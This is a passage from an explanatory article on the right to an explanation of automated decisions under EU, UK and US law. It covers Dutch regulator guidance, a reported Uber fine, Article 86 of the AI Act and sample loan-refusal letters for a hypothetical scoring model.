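The AP goes further on opaque models, saying that an organisation has to establish *before* using one whether it will be able to explain the decisions. The AP thinks no current technique seems sufficient for such models. For fully automated decisions with significant effects, this comes close in practice to Rudin's position, although the AP bases it on a duty to explain rather than a comparison of accuracy. The AP also does not accept a language model's account of its own output as an explanation.

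The AP wants plain wording and cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear. It warns against telling someone that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", and would prefer the letter to say that the amount they asked for had the greatest influence. That sentence is easier to read but leaves out the baseline, which in our loan case determines whether income or debt ranks first.

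Trade secrets and the risk of gaming can justify a shorter explanation under the draft, but never a complete refusal to explain. The organisation has to point to a concrete risk, tell the person that it has held something back and say why.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the AP doesn't appear to have published a final version. It was quicker with its guidance on human involvement in such decisions, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced in July 2025, less than four months after that guidance's consultation closed. The draft on explanations isn't binding, but it indicates how the AP may read the law when it investigates a company.

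### A fine under appeal

In August 2026, the AP fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and for not telling drivers enough about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 if it flagged possible fraud or if customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently.

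Drivers without an account lost their income from Uber, so the impact was easy to establish. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum is 4 percent, or about €1.78 billion. The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two violations, so nobody outside the case can tell how much of it was for the missing information.

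Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, Uber told reporters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the problem affected few drivers. The article gives Uber's figure of 126 deactivations for low ratings across Europe in 2021. Uber also says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and the courts have not given a final ruling.

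### The AI Act and decisions with a person in the loop

Article 22 may no longer apply once a company adds a human reviewer, even if the reviewer relies heavily on the software. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

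The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the list includes credit assessment, recruitment, education, and life and health insurance. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a person has made the decision with the help of a score.

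| Decision | Personal explanation under the GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a film | Normally not, because the effect is too small | No |
| Software refuses a loan | Yes | Adds little |
| A loan officer refuses a loan because of a score | Uncertain for the officer's decision, though computing the score may count as a decision itself | Yes |
| Software suspends a driver's account | Yes | Adds little |

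The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the main duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay gives standards bodies time to publish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) also lists a grace period for the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

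Legal 500 describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. If the postponement covers nothing else, that right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. However, the rule that makes a system high-risk is postponed, so Article 86 may not cover any systems before December 2027. An applicant who needs an explanation before then is safer relying on the GDPR.

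Some applicants may have to wait beyond that date, because the Act covers a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced its model in November 2027 and kept the same design could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the main difference is that UK organisations can now automate significant decisions on the basis of their legitimate interests, while the EU accepts only contract, law or consent. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result, including through a human review. The law firm warns that Uber's process wouldn't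 necessarily have been legal in the UK either.

The relaxation doesn't cover special category data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, the bank can fully automate it only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a ground and there is also a substantial public interest. Our bank could therefore automatically refuse a loan based on income and debt, but if it added sickness benefit to the model, it would face much the same restrictions as an EU bank.

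British courts can take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. A bank can use the ICO's contextual factors to decide how much to say beyond the minimum.

### The United States

American law applies the same rules to credit refusals however serious they are, and whether a person or a machine made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify a consumer it has refused. It must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

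The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons for a credit denial is unlikely to help her. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason, even if the problem was that she had moved recently.

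The commentary also suggests two ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. These are two different baselines. Regulation B assumes a scorecard that adds points for each factor, but we can apply it to our bank by using Shapley values:

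| Comparison that the commentary allows | Income | Debt | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed (50 points) | −30 | 0 | Income |
| All applicants (45 points on average) | −17.5 | −7.5 | Income and debt |

Both letters would be acceptable. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, a separate law requires the lender to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

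Here too, the rules on sensitive data restrict the decision more than they add to the explanation required. Lenders can't treat applicants worse because of race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, among other grounds.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but that can't remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and Regulation B.

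Broader rules are due to take effect in two states on 1 January 2027. California's will cover automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses will have to notify people before using it, let them opt out in some cases, and explain on request how it used their information to produce its output. But California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law. This probably includes most of what a consumer tells a bank in a loan application, so the new rules will matter more to a rejected job applicant than to our loan applicant.

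Colorado passed its first general law on high-risk AI in 2024. That version required a company that used such a system in an adverse decision to state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. People could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Colorado's rules haven't taken effect, and litigation makes it risky to rely on their content or their January start date. A presidential order of December 2025 also singled out Colorado's law for criticism and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

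### One refusal, several letters

These rules would produce different letters for our applicant. The samples below show the kind of notice that would probably satisfy each regime, but no regulator has approved them. In a real letter, the bank would also have to say where it draws the line between high and low.

**European Union, where software alone made the decision:**

> We have refused your loan. Our software made this decision automatically, using two facts: your low income and your high debt. You scored 20, which is the score every applicant starts with, and we approve scores of 50 or more. A high income adds 30 points, low debt adds 10, and having both adds another 20. With a high income and the same debt, you would have scored 50 and we would have approved the loan. With low debt and the same income, you would have scored 30 and we would still have refused it. You can correct these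 facts, give us your view, ask a member of staff to review the decision, or contest it. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The first paragraph uses the Court's remark about varying the data, and the second adds the weights and steps that the AP wants in a personal explanation. The bank could give the second paragraph only to applicants who ask. If the model had thousands of interacting parts, the bank couldn't write the second paragraph, and the AP might ask whether the bank should have automated the decision.

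**European Union, where a loan officer made the decision and Article 86 applies:**

> A loan officer refused your application after considering a score from an AI system. The system gave you 20 out of 80 points, based on your income and debt. The officer relied mainly on this score and found nothing else in your file that outweighed it. If your income had been high, your score would have met our usual minimum of 50.

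This letter must accurately describe what both the officer and the model did. If the officer never opened the file, the bank should have sent the first letter instead.

**United Kingdom:**

> We refused your loan automatically because your income was too low for our scoring system to approve it. Reducing your debt alone would not have changed the result. You can send us further information, ask a person to review the decision, or contest it.

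This meets the basic safeguards in fewer words. The applicant can still ask for the data the bank holds about her and for information about the decision's logic, so a bank that operates in both places might find it simpler to use the EU letter.

**United States, under federal law:**

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reason is your income.

The bank would add its name and address, a standard paragraph about discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises it. It could list debt as a second reason if it compared her with all applicants. If it did, Regulation B wouldn't require it to warn her that paying off the debt wouldn't be enough.

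**Colorado, if the final rules resemble the 2024 version:**

> An automated system calculated the score that decided your application. It used your income, which you gave us, and your debt, which we got from a credit bureau. You can correct either fact and appeal to a person.

The bank would add this to the federal letter. The applicant would then know more about where the facts came from, but still not what would have changed the result.

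### Does the explanation have to be true?

Critics object that these rules require organisations to explain their decisions but provide no routine way to check that the explanations are faithful. A bank can make a letter concise and intelligible just by writing it well. The rules don't limit how far an attribution may depart from the model or require the tests researchers use to measure this. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest that a specific but false letter might satisfy most applicants.

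CK's case supports the critics. The explanation she received suggested that her credit was very good, and the mismatch emerged only because she went to court. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must let the person verify its accuracy. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that she could check her personal data, but didn't require the agency to give her a way to check the explanation itself.

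Defenders of the rules can reply that the law already requires true explanations. The Court required the procedure and principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually scored. An organisation that invents a reason breaks both rules. European authorities can also demand all the information they need for an investigation, including what a company keeps from its customers. Similarly, the law forbids companies from publishing false accounts, even though most people can't audit them.

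That reply describes the law correctly. But accountants check accounts against agreed standards, and no such standard exists for a list of reasons. An authority with full access to our bank's model would find that two different letters were accurate, one naming income and the other naming income and debt, and either would satisfy the American commentary.

A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring banks to state their baseline and to report how many past refusals change when they alter the fact named as the main reason. The Dutch draft asks organisations to evaluate their explanations regularly, partly by collecting feedback from the people involved. That feedback can show whether people understood a letter, but usually not whether the letter was accurate.
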